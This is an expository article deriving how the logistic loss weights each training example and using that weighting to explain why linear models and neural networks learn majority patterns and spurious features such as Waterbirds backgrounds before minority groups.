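# How the logistic loss weights training examples, and what this does to early training

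## The margin, the logistic loss and the weight on each example

The logistic loss is the standard measure of error for training a model to sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Cross-entropy, its version for many classes, is the usual training objective for image classifiers and language models. Training corrects the model in many small steps. Under the logistic loss, each example's contribution to these corrections is, other things being equal, proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. Examples that the model gets wrong therefore contribute much more than examples that it confidently gets right.

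A model that has learned nothing gives both labels the same probability, so all examples count about equally at the start. As the model learns, some examples come to count more than others, which affects the order in which it learns patterns in the data. It tends to learn patterns that help with most examples first, it learns rare classes later, and it is slow to unlearn a misleading pattern it picked up early. To explain this, we first define some terms and then work out a short derivative.

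### Scores, margins and gradient descent

A classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, for example, is trained on pairs (x, y), where x is a picture, stored as a list of numbers, and y is its label, +1 for a waterbird and -1 for a landbird. The classifier computes a single number from the picture, the score f(x). The sign of the score is the predicted label, and its distance from zero indicates how confident the prediction is. In a linear model, the score is a sum of the input numbers, each multiplied by a coefficient. In a neural network, it is the output of many layers of such sums, with nonlinear steps in between. In both, the score depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the search for good values of them.

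The margin of an example is the label times the score, m = y f(x). A landbird has label -1, so a score of -3 gives it a margin of 3 and a score of 2 gives it a margin of -2. For either class, a positive margin means the example is classified correctly, and a large positive margin means it is classified correctly with confidence.

The logistic loss turns the margin m into a penalty, log(1 + exp(-m)), where log is the natural logarithm. The penalty is 0.693 at a margin of zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. For a badly misclassified example, it roughly equals the margin's absolute value. The training loss L is the average penalty over all n training examples.

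Gradient descent is the usual method for making L small. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the loss as a landscape, where each point is a choice of parameters and the height is the loss. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points uphill. The method computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step downhill, and repeats. A number called the learning rate sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples to save time. The formulas below still apply, with the average taken over the batch.

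### Deriving the weight

The chain rule gives a single example's contribution to the gradient. With u = -m, where m is the margin, the loss on the example is log(1 + exp(u)), and its derivative with respect to u is exp(u)/(1 + exp(u)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(u) gives 1/(1 + exp(-u)), which is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one. Since u = -m, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is -sigmoid(-m).

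The parameters affect the margin only through the score. The gradient of the margin is therefore y grad f(x), where grad f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each parameter. Multiplying the two pieces gives the gradient of the loss on one example:

-sigmoid(-m) y grad f(x)

Averaging over the training set gives the gradient of the whole training loss:

grad L = -(1/n) × [the sum over all examples of sigmoid(-m) y grad f(x)]

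*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) goes through the same steps for a linear model, where grad f(x) is the input x with a 1 appended for the constant term.

Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, which cancels the minus sign, so each step adds up the terms sigmoid(-m) y grad f(x). In each term, y grad f(x) is the direction in parameter space that raises that example's margin fastest. The factor sigmoid(-m) = 1/(1 + exp(m)) is the example weight. It lies between zero and one and scales the example's contribution to the step.

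The weight also has a reading as a probability. A logistic model takes sigmoid(f(x)) as the probability that the label is +1, which leaves 1 - sigmoid(f(x)), or equivalently sigmoid(-f(x)), for the label -1. In both cases the probability of the correct label comes out as sigmoid(m). The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is why it coincides with cross-entropy for two classes. The example weight is what remains:

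sigmoid(-m) = 1 - sigmoid(m) = 1 - (probability of the correct label)

| Margin m | Probability of the correct label | Logistic loss | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| -2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

At the negative end of the table, the weight stays below one. An example with a margin of -4 already has a weight of 0.982, and lowering the margin to -10 adds less than 0.02. Every example starts with a weight near 0.5, so its weight can at most roughly double during training.

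As a positive margin m grows, the weight keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it. When m is large, the 1 in 1/(1 + exp(m)) is negligible and the weight is close to exp(-m), so each further unit of margin divides it by about 2.7. Going from a margin of zero to a margin of six cuts the weight by a factor of 200. The weights therefore become unequal during training mostly because easy examples lose weight, and only to a small extent because hard ones gain it. Even when a model classifies every training example correctly, each example still contributes a little to the gradient. Over very long training, these small contributions move a linear model towards the max-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible.

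With more than two classes, the model produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into a list of probabilities, p, that add up to one. The list y has a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) gives the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class k as p_k - y_k. This residual, p - y, takes the place of the single weight in the two-class case. For the correct class it is -(1 - p_k), whose size is the familiar weight, one minus the probability of the correct label. For each wrong class it is the probability the model gives to that class. A descent step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, with the largest reduction for the wrong class that has the highest probability.

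For two classes, the residual has entries -w and +w, where w is the example weight, and taking f(x) to be the difference between the two logits recovers the earlier formula. The initial size of the residual depends on the number of classes. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes gives the correct one 0.1, so the residual on the correct class starts at size 0.9 instead of 0.5. With a thousand classes, it starts at 0.999. The weight on the correct class can then barely increase for hard examples, so nearly all of the later inequality must come from its decrease for easy ones.

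### The weights that other losses produce

The derivation first depends on the logistic loss when we take the derivative with respect to the margin. Any loss that depends only on the margin also gives each example a weight, equal to minus the slope of the loss at that example's margin. We can therefore compare these losses by the weights they give.

| Margin m | Logistic | Exponential | Hinge | Squared |
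|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.982 | 54.6 | 1 | 5 |
| -2 | 0.881 | 7.39 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.135 | 0 | -1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 | -3 |

Under the exponential loss, exp(-m), an example's weight is also exp(-m). This loss is almost identical to the logistic loss for confidently correct examples, but its weight grows without limit for wrong ones. An example at a margin of -4 weighs as much as 55 examples at zero under the exponential loss, compared with two under the logistic loss. A single mislabelled picture can therefore dominate the gradient.

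The hinge loss, max(0, 1 - m), is the loss of the support vector machine, a linear classifier that was dominant before deep learning. Its weight is one below a margin of one and zero above it, with a kink in the loss at exactly one. An example therefore contributes nothing to training while its margin is above one. *On the Learning Behavior of Logistic and Softmax Losses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) notes that such examples have no effect on a support vector machine's decision boundary, while every example has some effect under the logistic loss.

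For labels of +1 and -1, the squared error between label and score equals (1 - m) squared. Half of it has the weight 1 - m, which turns negative beyond a margin of one. Gradient descent then pulls the score back towards the label, although the classification is correct. A margin of 3 has the same loss as a margin of -1. In *Additive Logistic Regression*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000) object to squared error because it penalises answers for being "too correct". In their experience, squared error still worked quite well, though losses that keep falling as the margin grows did better.

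Whether the ceiling on the logistic weight helps depends on the task. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider it a weakness, because severe errors get hardly more weight than moderate ones. Of the five losses they compare, they prefer the squared hinge, max(0, 1 - m) squared, whose weight grows linearly as the margin m falls below 1 and is zero when m is 1 or more. However, they study ranking, where the margin is a positive example's score minus a negative example's, and the aim is to score the positive example higher. The weight curves have the same shapes in ordinary classification, but the preference for the squared hinge may not carry over, especially when some of the labels are wrong. Focal loss and several other designs deliberately reshape the logistic curve.

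### Boosting

In neural network training, the example weight comes from the loss and doesn't have to be computed separately. Example weights were central to boosting, an older family of methods that builds an accurate classifier out of many crude rules, each only somewhat better than guessing. The best-known form of boosting is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995.

*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) describes AdaBoost, which starts with equal weights on all examples and trains a first rule. It then raises the weights of the examples that the rule got wrong, lowers the others, trains a second rule on the reweighted data, and repeats this for many rounds. The final classifier is a weighted vote in which more accurate rules have larger coefficients. If a rule has a weighted error rate e, its coefficient is half the logarithm of (1 - e)/e.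 AdaBoost multiplies an example's weight by the exponential of that coefficient if the rule was wrong and divides by it if the rule was right.

If the first rule misclassifies 20 per cent of the examples, its coefficient is half the logarithm of four, about 0.69, and the exponential of that is two. AdaBoost therefore doubles the weights of the misclassified examples and halves the rest. After rescaling, the misclassified examples carry exactly half of the total weight. Friedman and colleagues prove that this holds in every round, so the most recent rule does no better than chance on the new weights, and the next rule has to differ from it.

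The product of these updates over all the rounds so far gives each example a weight proportional to exp(-y f(x)), where f(x) is the running vote. This is the example weight of the exponential loss, so AdaBoost in effect minimises that loss step by step, though its inventors derived it another way. Schapire reports, from joint work with Michael Collins and Yoram Singer, that switching to the logistic loss only requires replacing exp(-y f(x)) with 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))). *Smoothly Giving up* (2023) uses the general form of this rule, in which the weights equal minus the slope of the chosen margin loss, to derive a version of boosting that is more robust to bad data.

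In LogitBoost, which Friedman and colleagues proposed for minimising the logistic loss directly, "weight" means something different. The algorithm fits each new rule by weighted least squares, with the weight p(1 - p), where p is the model's probability for the positive class. This weight is largest when p is 0.5 and small when p is near 0 or 1, even if the model is confidently wrong. But the rule's target is the residual divided by p(1 - p), so the product of weight and target is again the residual, whose size is one minus the probability of the correct label. This equivalence can fail in practice, because Friedman and colleagues cap the target at a value between 2 and 4 to avoid numerical trouble. For an example whose correct label has a probability of 0.018, a cap of 4 cuts the product from 0.98 to about 0.07.

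Unlike gradient descent, boosting also rescales its example weights to add up to one after each round, so only their relative sizes matter. When a neural network is trained by gradient descent, the whole gradient tends to shrink as these weights shrink, and at a fixed learning rate progress slows on everything the model has yet to learn.

### Core features, spurious features and Waterbirds

Which examples keep a high weight depends on what the model has learned so far. A model can learn to classify most of its training data correctly by using a spurious feature, which agrees with the label for most training examples but may not at test time. A core feature determines the label both in training and at test time. Papers also call core features invariant, stable or signal features, and spurious features shortcuts.

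*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes core from spurious features by splitting the input into two parts. The core features are the part whose distribution, given the label, is the same in training and at test time, and the spurious features are the part whose distribution changes. Researchers have not agreed on a single formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out, but the cases they study most are clear under any of the definitions in use.

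The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled waterbirds, and all other species are labelled landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on land. In the test set, each type is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The bird is the core feature, and the background is the spurious one.

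Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, sort such data by whether the spurious feature matches the label. With both coded as +1 or -1, the majority group consists of the examples where they are equal and the minority group of those where they are opposite. In Waterbirds each group has two parts, one for each label. The training counts, which *ExMap* (2024) lists, are these:

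| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 (majority) | 184 (minority) |
| Waterbirds | 56 (minority) | 1,057 (majority) |

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95 per cent) correctly and get every minority image wrong. Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four cells. The standard network in the 2019 experiments, a ResNet50 pretrained on other images, fitted all of the Waterbirds training images. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3 per cent, with the four cells weighted by their training proportions, but its accuracy on the worst cell was only 60.0 per cent.

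*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds in this dataset should be labelled as landbirds. Some of the error on the smallest cells may therefore come from wrong labels rather than the background, which calls for some caution in interpreting small differences between methods.

### From weight to influence

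The example weight only partly measures how much an example influences the model, because the gradient is the weight multiplied by grad f(x), and the size of grad f(x) differs between examples. In a linear model, grad f(x) is the input, so if two pictures have equal weights, the one with larger pixel values has the larger gradient.

The effect is strongest at the start of training, when the weights are nearly equal and cannot account for differences between examples. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, measured the size of each example's gradient in untrained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Ranking the examples by gradient size gave nearly the same order as ranking them by input size. Discarding the lowest-ranked images by either measure did no better than discarding images at random. An earlier version of the paper by Paul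 and colleagues had reported that gradient sizes before training could identify valuable examples. Kirsch traced that result to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues corrected it.

Paul and colleagues show that the size of the residual p - y approximates the size of an example's whole gradient when the gradients of the logits are about equally large across examples and roughly at right angles to one another. In their experiments, the approximation became good within the first few epochs (passes through the training set). They averaged each example's residual size at that stage over ten training runs, and found that training on only the half of CIFAR-10 with the largest averages did not reduce final accuracy. The weight is therefore a fairly good guide to differences in gradient size soon after training begins, though a poor one before it.

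Even the full gradient gives only an upper bound on an example's influence. Paul and colleagues prove that removing one example from a training step changes how fast the loss on any other example falls, by at most a constant times the size of the removed example's gradient. An example with a small gradient therefore has little influence on that step, but one with a large gradient may also have little influence if other examples' gradients point in the opposite direction.

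If the gradients of the score are of similar size, a group's contribution to the loss gradient is roughly proportional to its number of examples times their average weight. The minority share of the weight is the sum of the example weights over the minority group divided by the sum over all examples. When every weight is one half, this share in Waterbirds is 240 out of 4,795, or 5 per cent. Suppose the 56 waterbirds on land have a margin of -2, and so a weight of 0.881 each, while the 3,498 landbirds on land have reached a margin of 4, with a weight of 0.018 each. Each of these misclassified waterbirds then has 49 times the weight of one of those landbirds, but the landbirds still have the larger total weight, about 63 against 49, because there are more of them. A practitioner can offset the difference in counts with an importance weight, a fixed factor on an example's loss that multiplies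 the example weight.

Li and colleagues derive an exact version of this trade-off between the number of examples in each class and their weights. Most classifiers have a constant term, which shifts all scores by the same amount, and its entry in grad f(x) is 1 for every example. When training has settled at a minimum, the gradient for the constant term is zero, so the example weights of the positive class must add up to the same total as those of the negative class. If one class has ten times as many examples, its average weight must be one tenth of the other's. In 100 simulated runs with classes in that proportion, the ratio of the average weights was 10.05. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so at such a minimum the average waterbird would have 3.3 times the weight of the average landbird. The model would then, on average, give the wrong label 3.3 times as much probability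 on a waterbird as on a landbird.

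## From equal weights to unequal ones: two groups in a linear model

In a linear model whose coefficients all start at zero, every example has a weight of exactly one half at the first step. Hard examples therefore get no extra weight at first, and the majority group determines the direction of the first updates. The minority group's share of the total weight grows only later.

### The first updates follow the average

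The gradient of a linear model's score is the input x, so these first updates move the coefficients along half the average of y x over the training set. Each entry of this average measures how well one feature agrees with the label. If a core feature always equals the label, and a spurious feature of the same size equals the label for 95 per cent of examples and has the opposite sign for the rest, their entries are 1 and 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9. After the first step, the model relies on the spurious feature nine tenths as much as on the core feature.

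This phase ends gradually. For a margin m near zero, the weight is close to 1/2 - m/4, so an example with a margin of 0.4 still has a weight of 0.40. The updates change direction noticeably only when the majority's margins approach one, where the weight is 0.27.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, trace a lasting error to these first updates. They studied why models use a spurious feature even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Earlier explanations mostly assumed either that the core feature was noisy, so the spurious one added real information, or that the spurious feature was simpler for a network to learn. They removed both conditions and found that models still used the spurious feature.

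They argue that while the loss is about the same on all points, gradient descent "absorbs" the correlation, because the updates increase the spurious coefficient in proportion to it. Later gradients could in principle undo this, but they are so small that it takes exponentially long. They call the difference in group sizes that causes this effect a statistical skew, and distinguish it from a geometric skew, which depends on where the points lie and affects even the max-margin classifier.

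### The four-point data set

In the simplest dataset that Nagarajan and colleagues use to show this, each example has two features. The core feature is the label y. The spurious feature is +By for a fraction p of the examples, the majority group, and -By for the remaining 1 - p, the minority group, where B is the size of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. Two labels and two groups give four distinct points, like the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. Setting p = 0.95 matches the proportions in Waterbirds.

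A linear model without a constant term has two coefficients here, w_core and w_sp. All majority examples have the same margin, and so do all minority examples:

m_maj = w_core + B w_sp

m_min = w_core - B w_sp

Training is easiest to follow under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. The time t then corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so at a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps. Let s_maj and s_min be the example weights of the two groups, and let a prime stand for the rate of change over time. The general formula for the gradient gives

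w_core' = p s_maj + (1-p) s_min

w_sp' = B [p s_maj - (1-p) s_min]

Both groups push the core coefficient up. The majority also pushes the spurious coefficient up, while the minority pushes it down. The spurious coefficient therefore grows when the minority has less than half of the total weight and shrinks when it has more.

Substituting these rates into the two margins gives the equations for the rest of the example:

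m_maj' = p(1+B²) s_maj + (1-p)(1-B²) s_min

m_min' = p(1-B²) s_maj + (1-p)(1+B²) s_min

The factor 1 + B², the squared length of an input, determines how much a group's updates raise its own margin. The factor 1 - B² determines how they affect the other group's margin. If B is below 1, the core feature is the larger one, and each group's updates also raise the other group's margin. If B is above 1, they lower it, and the majority's updates have the larger effect at the start because the majority has far more total weight.

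### Features of equal size

When B = 1, the factor 1 - B² is zero and the groups no longer affect each other. The majority margin m obeys m' = 2p/(1 + exp(m)). Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(m) and integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives an exact solution:

m + exp(m) = 1 + 2pt

The minority margin obeys the same equation with 1 - p in place of p. With p = 0.95, the minority follows the same curve as the majority, 19 times more slowly. Solving for the margins at several times gives these values:

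| Time t | Majority margin | Minority margin | Minority share of the weight | Core coefficient | Spurious coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.84 | 0.44 | 27% | 1.64 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 5.22 | 2.18 | 50% | 3.70 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 7.55 | 4.57 | 51% | 6.06 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 | 9.85 | 6.90 | 50% | 8.38 | 1.47 |

By t = 10, the majority weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.055, and the minority weight to 0.39. A minority example now counts seven times as much as a majority example, but there are 19 majority examples for each minority one, so the minority group still has only 27 per cent of the total weight. Its share reaches one half near t = 100, when the two groups' pushes on the spurious coefficient cancel and the coefficient stops growing.

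It hardly falls afterwards. The minority share stays very slightly above one half, and the coefficient drifts from its peak of 1.52 down to 1.47. When both margins are large, each weight is close to exp(-m), and the two pushes balance when p exp(-m_maj) = (1-p) exp(-m_min). The margins then differ by ln(p/(1-p)), and since they also differ by twice the spurious coefficient, that coefficient settles at

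½ ln(p/(1-p)) = ½ ln 19 = 1.47

This is half the value it would have if the spurious feature were the only input. The model never unlearns the correlation it learned at the start, but it relies on the spurious feature relatively less over time because the core coefficient keeps growing.

Both margins are positive from the first step, so accuracy on the four training points does not show any of this. The weakness appears if the spurious feature is stronger at test time than it was in training. A minority example with a spurious feature of size b has margin w_core - b w_sp, which is negative once b exceeds w_core / w_sp. To cause an error, the feature must exceed 1.4 times its training size at t = 10, 2.4 times at t = 100, and 5.7 times at t = 10,000.

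### A larger spurious feature

Doubling the spurious feature to B = 2, with p still at 0.95, makes the two groups interfere with each other:

m_maj' = 4.75 s_maj - 0.15 s_min

m_min' = -2.85 s_maj + 0.25 s_min

With both weights at one half, the majority margin starts to rise at a rate of 2.3 and the minority margin starts to fall at a rate of 1.3. For general B and p, the initial rate of the minority margin is ½[1 - B²(2p-1)], so the minority margin falls at first whenever

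B²(2p-1) > 1

The size B enters twice because a larger feature gives its coefficient a larger gradient and also makes each unit of that coefficient change the score by more. At p = 0.95, the spurious feature only has to be 5 per cent larger than the core feature for the condition to hold, but at p = 0.6 it has to be more than 2.2 times as large. In a balanced data set (p = 0.5), the condition never holds.

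There is no simple formula for the two margins when B = 2, but numerical integration gives the following path:

| Time t | Majority margin | Minority margin | Minority share of the weight | Core coefficient | Spurious coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | -0.7 | 15% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 4.1 | 2.6 | -1.1 | 37.5% | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 3.3 | -0.8 | 51% | 1.24 | 1.03 |
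| 21.7 | 3.8 | 0 | 54% | 1.89 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 51% | 3.60 | 0.77 |

At t = 1, the minority margin is -0.74 and still falling, but more slowly. The majority weight has dropped to 0.20, so the majority's downward pull on the minority margin has shrunk from 1.43 to 0.57. The minority's upward push has grown only slightly, from 0.13 to 0.17.

The minority margin reaches its lowest point, -1.12, at about t = 4.1, when the pull and the push are equal. Setting m_min' to zero gives the minority's share of the weight at this point, (B² - 1)/(2B²), which is 37.5 per cent for B = 2. The turn comes mostly from the majority's loss of weight. The majority weight has fallen to about 0.066, less than a seventh of its initial value, while the minority weight has risen by half, from 0.50 to 0.75.

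The spurious coefficient keeps growing for some time after the minority margin starts to rise. While the minority share is between 37.5 and 50 per cent, the core coefficient rises fast enough to outweigh this growth. Shortly before t = 10, the share passes one half and the spurious coefficient starts to fall. By then both groups' pushes are weak, because the majority has little weight per example and the minority has few examples. The minority margin never rises faster than about 0.08 per unit of time, so after falling for about 4 units, it takes more than 17 to get back to zero, near t = 22.

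Until then, the model classifies exactly the same examples correctly as a model that uses only the spurious feature. At a learning rate of 0.001, this lasts for about 22,000 steps. The problem is hard to see from the average training loss, which has dropped 80 per cent by t = 4.1, from 0.693 to 0.136, while the loss on a minority example has doubled to 1.40.

The spurious coefficient again settles at a positive value, ln(p/(1-p))/(2B), which is 0.74 here. Multiplied by B, it contributes 1.47 to the score, as before. It first peaks at 1.03, well above its final value, whereas with B = 1 it overshot by only 0.05. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that under the exponential loss the coefficient never exceeds its final value. The difference comes from the weights of misclassified examples. Under the exponential loss these grow without limit, so the minority can stop the coefficient's growth sooner.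 Under the logistic loss the minority weight never exceeds 0.76 in this example, so the two groups balance only after the majority weight has fallen further.

### How slowly the reliance fades

For large t in the case B = 1, the core coefficient is close to ln t - 0.83, so the ratio of the spurious coefficient to the core coefficient is roughly

1.47/(ln t - 0.83)

The ratio falls to 0.2 at about t = 3,600 and to 0.1 only at about t = 5.7 million. The max-margin classifier for this data set puts zero weight on the spurious feature. Gradient descent converges to that classifier, but too slowly for any practical training run to get close.

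Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general bound for linear models trained with the exponential loss. It allows any number of core features, as long as these have the same distribution in both groups. The ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to that of the core features falls as 1/ln t times a factor that grows with the strength of the correlation. In the upper bound, this factor is ln(p/(1-p)), which is 0 when p = 0.5, 0.41 when p = 0.6, 2.9 when p = 0.95 and 4.6 when p = 0.99. Earlier work on convergence to the max-margin classifier already gave the slow 1/ln t rate, but not its dependence on the correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues also state a bound for the logistic loss on the four points, but the fraction inside its upper limit is upside down, which would make the limit negative. The exact solution above is therefore more reliable.

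They also trained the four-point model with the logistic loss, using B = 1, 2,048 examples, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.001. The spurious coefficient, divided by the length of the whole coefficient vector, seemed to level off, at a higher value for larger p. According to the exact solution, it was still falling, but too slowly to see on a plot.

### Changing the group sizes without moving any point

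In most real data, a small minority group differs from the majority in more than its size. Its examples may lie in different places, which can make even the max-margin classifier use the spurious feature. To isolate the effect of group size, Nagarajan and colleagues copied existing examples. Copies add terms to the gradient but no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same.

One of their experiments used 30,000 images of handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They made two versions of every image by adding a second channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. The added channel agreed with the label in one version and contradicted it in the other. These 60,000 images formed a balanced control set. For the skewed set, they repeated images from the majority version until it outnumbered the minority version by ten to one, giving 330,000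 images. They trained a fully connected network on each set and tested it with the added channel made stronger or weaker and with only one of the two groups present.

The network trained on the skewed set was less robust to these changes. Both networks trained for 50 passes through their data, so the one trained on the skewed set made 5.5 times as many updates. In the linear model, longer training reduces the relative reliance on the spurious feature, so the extra updates should have made this network more robust, if anything. This makes the result more convincing.

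A second experiment used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a coloured line across each image as the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues made ten copies of each of 5,000 images, each with a different line, for a control set of 50,000. They then added more copies of the images whose line matched the label, which made a skewed set of about 410,000 images with a matching line and 45,000 without. The network trained on the skewed set was again less robust, but the one trained on the control set was not fully robust either. Since the control set had neither kind of skew, they suspect a further cause specific to how neural networks learn.

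Nagarajan and colleagues' test on health data is closer to the theory, because it uses a linear model and the logistic loss. The task is to predict obesity from 20 features such as height and eating habits. They made the use of public transport a spurious feature, again by copying examples, so that the majority group made up 75 per cent of one training set and 85 per cent of the other. Each set had 500 examples. They trained for up to 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, which corresponds to a time t of about 1,600. The coefficient on public transport moved very slowly towards its final value, which was close to zero, and it moved more slowly in the set with the larger majority.

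If the unequal group sizes cause the problem, weighting the groups equally should remove it. In the four-point model, an importance weight of p/(1-p), or 19, on each minority example makes the two groups' pushes on the spurious coefficient cancel at the start. The groups then have equal margins throughout training, and the coefficient stays at zero. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest sampling the minority more often, which is equivalent. When the groups are unknown, they suggest weight decay, which penalises large coefficients and greatly speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier.

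### Fitting the minority through noise

In the four-point model, the minority can only recover through the two features it shares with the majority. Real inputs contain many other numbers, which a model can use to fit individual examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the same pair of core and spurious features, with B = 10 and p = 0.9, and added 298 coordinates of random noise. They trained a linear model with the logistic loss on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10 per cent of examples.

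The model fitted the training data perfectly, with a final loss of about one billionth. After 50,000 epochs its test accuracy was still below 40 per cent, which is worse than guessing. It classified about 90 per cent of the majority-type test examples correctly but only about 30 per cent of the minority-type ones. The model had fewer coefficients than training examples, so the failure did not require an unusually large model.

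An update on a single example raises that example's margin in proportion to the squared length of its input. The core feature contributes about 1 to this squared length, the spurious feature 100 and the noise 298, so about three quarters of the gain comes from the noise, which is peculiar to that example. This part of the gain does not carry over to new minority examples, but it lowers the training example's weight as effectively as learning the core feature would. Once fitting the noise has raised the minority's margins, little weight remains to push the spurious coefficient down.

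Puli and colleagues explain the final state by convergence to the max-margin classifier, which relies on the spurious feature in this data. The four-point model thus gives too favourable a picture of how minority examples fare. In that model, they gain weight and are eventually classified correctly for the right reason. When a model can also fit noise, the same gain in weight can lead it to memorise them instead.

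### The majority first in other models

The four-point equations depend on a linear score, but a similar ordering holds much more widely. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the training loss of an arbitrary smooth model into a majority part and a minority part. They prove that if the minority part has a small gradient and small curvature, a descent step on the total loss also lowers the majority part nearly everywhere in parameter space. The exceptions lie in small regions around the points where the majority part is flat, such as its minima. Training from a random starting point therefore nearly always begins by fitting the majority. Inside the exceptional regions, descent on the total loss never raises the minority part, so this is where the model can improve its fit to the minority while its fit to the majority worsens.

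In the four-point model, a step lowers the majority loss exactly when m_maj' is positive, which is true throughout both cases above. It lowers the minority loss when m_min' is positive, which for B = 2 happens only after t = 4.1. The theorem does not apply directly to this example because it assumes that the minima of the majority loss are isolated points with positive curvature around them. The logistic loss on separable data keeps falling as the coefficients grow, so it has no minimum, but adding a small amount of weight decay creates one.

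Bachoc and colleagues also measured how much longer the minority takes. They counted the epochs until overall training accuracy reached 90 per cent, then the additional epochs until accuracy on the minority group reached the same level. In a set of satellite images where bluish pictures made up about 3 per cent, the additional time was 45 per cent of the initial time. In census data where high-income women made up about 3 per cent, it was 416 per cent. The relative delay can thus differ almost tenfold between minorities of similar size. The measurements do not separate the effect of a group's size from that of its difficulty, since either minority might have taken longer to learn even if the groups had been equal in size.

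### Squared loss and changing preferences

How long the spurious feature lasts depends strongly on the loss. With half the squared error in place of the logistic loss, the example weight is 1 - m, and the four-point model with B = 1 and p = 0.95 has a simple solution. The majority margin is 1 - exp(-1.9t) and the minority margin is 1 - exp(-0.1t), so the spurious coefficient is

w_sp = ½[exp(-0.1t) - exp(-1.9t)]

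Under the squared error, the spurious coefficient peaks at 0.40 near t = 1.6, for the same reason as before: the majority's margin grows first. It then decays exponentially, reaching 0.003 by t = 50. Under the logistic loss, it is still near its peak of 1.52 at t = 100. The squared error has a fixed target, a margin of one for every example, and both groups can meet it only if the spurious coefficient is zero. The logistic loss has no fixed target and keeps falling as the margins grow, even with a permanent gap between the groups.

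This difference matters for interpreting Jain, Nobahari and colleagues' *Bias in Motion* (2024), whose theory is for the squared loss. They study a linear classifier trained on a new random example at every step. The examples come from two groups, each a cloud of points with its own centre, spread and linear rule for the labels. For inputs with very many dimensions, they derive exact formulas for the loss on each group over time.

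When both groups follow the same rule and the position of the clouds is a spurious clue to the label, the classifier first aligns with that clue and later with the true rule. In the paper's main example, the clue alone classifies 90 per cent of the examples correctly. The classifier learns it on a timescale 161 times shorter than the one for the true rule, then drops it almost completely. The four-point model gives the same order, but the nearly complete recovery comes from the squared loss and does not happen with the logistic loss without regularisation.

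Jain and colleagues also find that the group with the lower loss can change during training. Suppose the two rules differ slightly, both clouds have the same centre, and one group makes up 80 per cent of the data but has only a tenth of the variance of the other. The loss on the smaller group drops faster at first because its larger inputs produce larger gradients. With small learning rates, training eventually favours the group with the larger product of its share of the data and its standard deviation. That product is 0.25 for the large group and 0.20 for the small one, so the large group ends up with the lower loss. If the centres also differ, an earlier phase precedes these two. It favours the group whose labels are more one-sided, since the classifier can predict many of them from the group's position alone.

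The margins cannot cross like this in the four-point model. The two groups share the same core feature, their inputs have the same length, and the spurious coefficient stays positive, so the majority margin is always larger. Group size therefore decides which group the model learns first only when other things are equal, since a minority with larger inputs can have the larger margin for a while.

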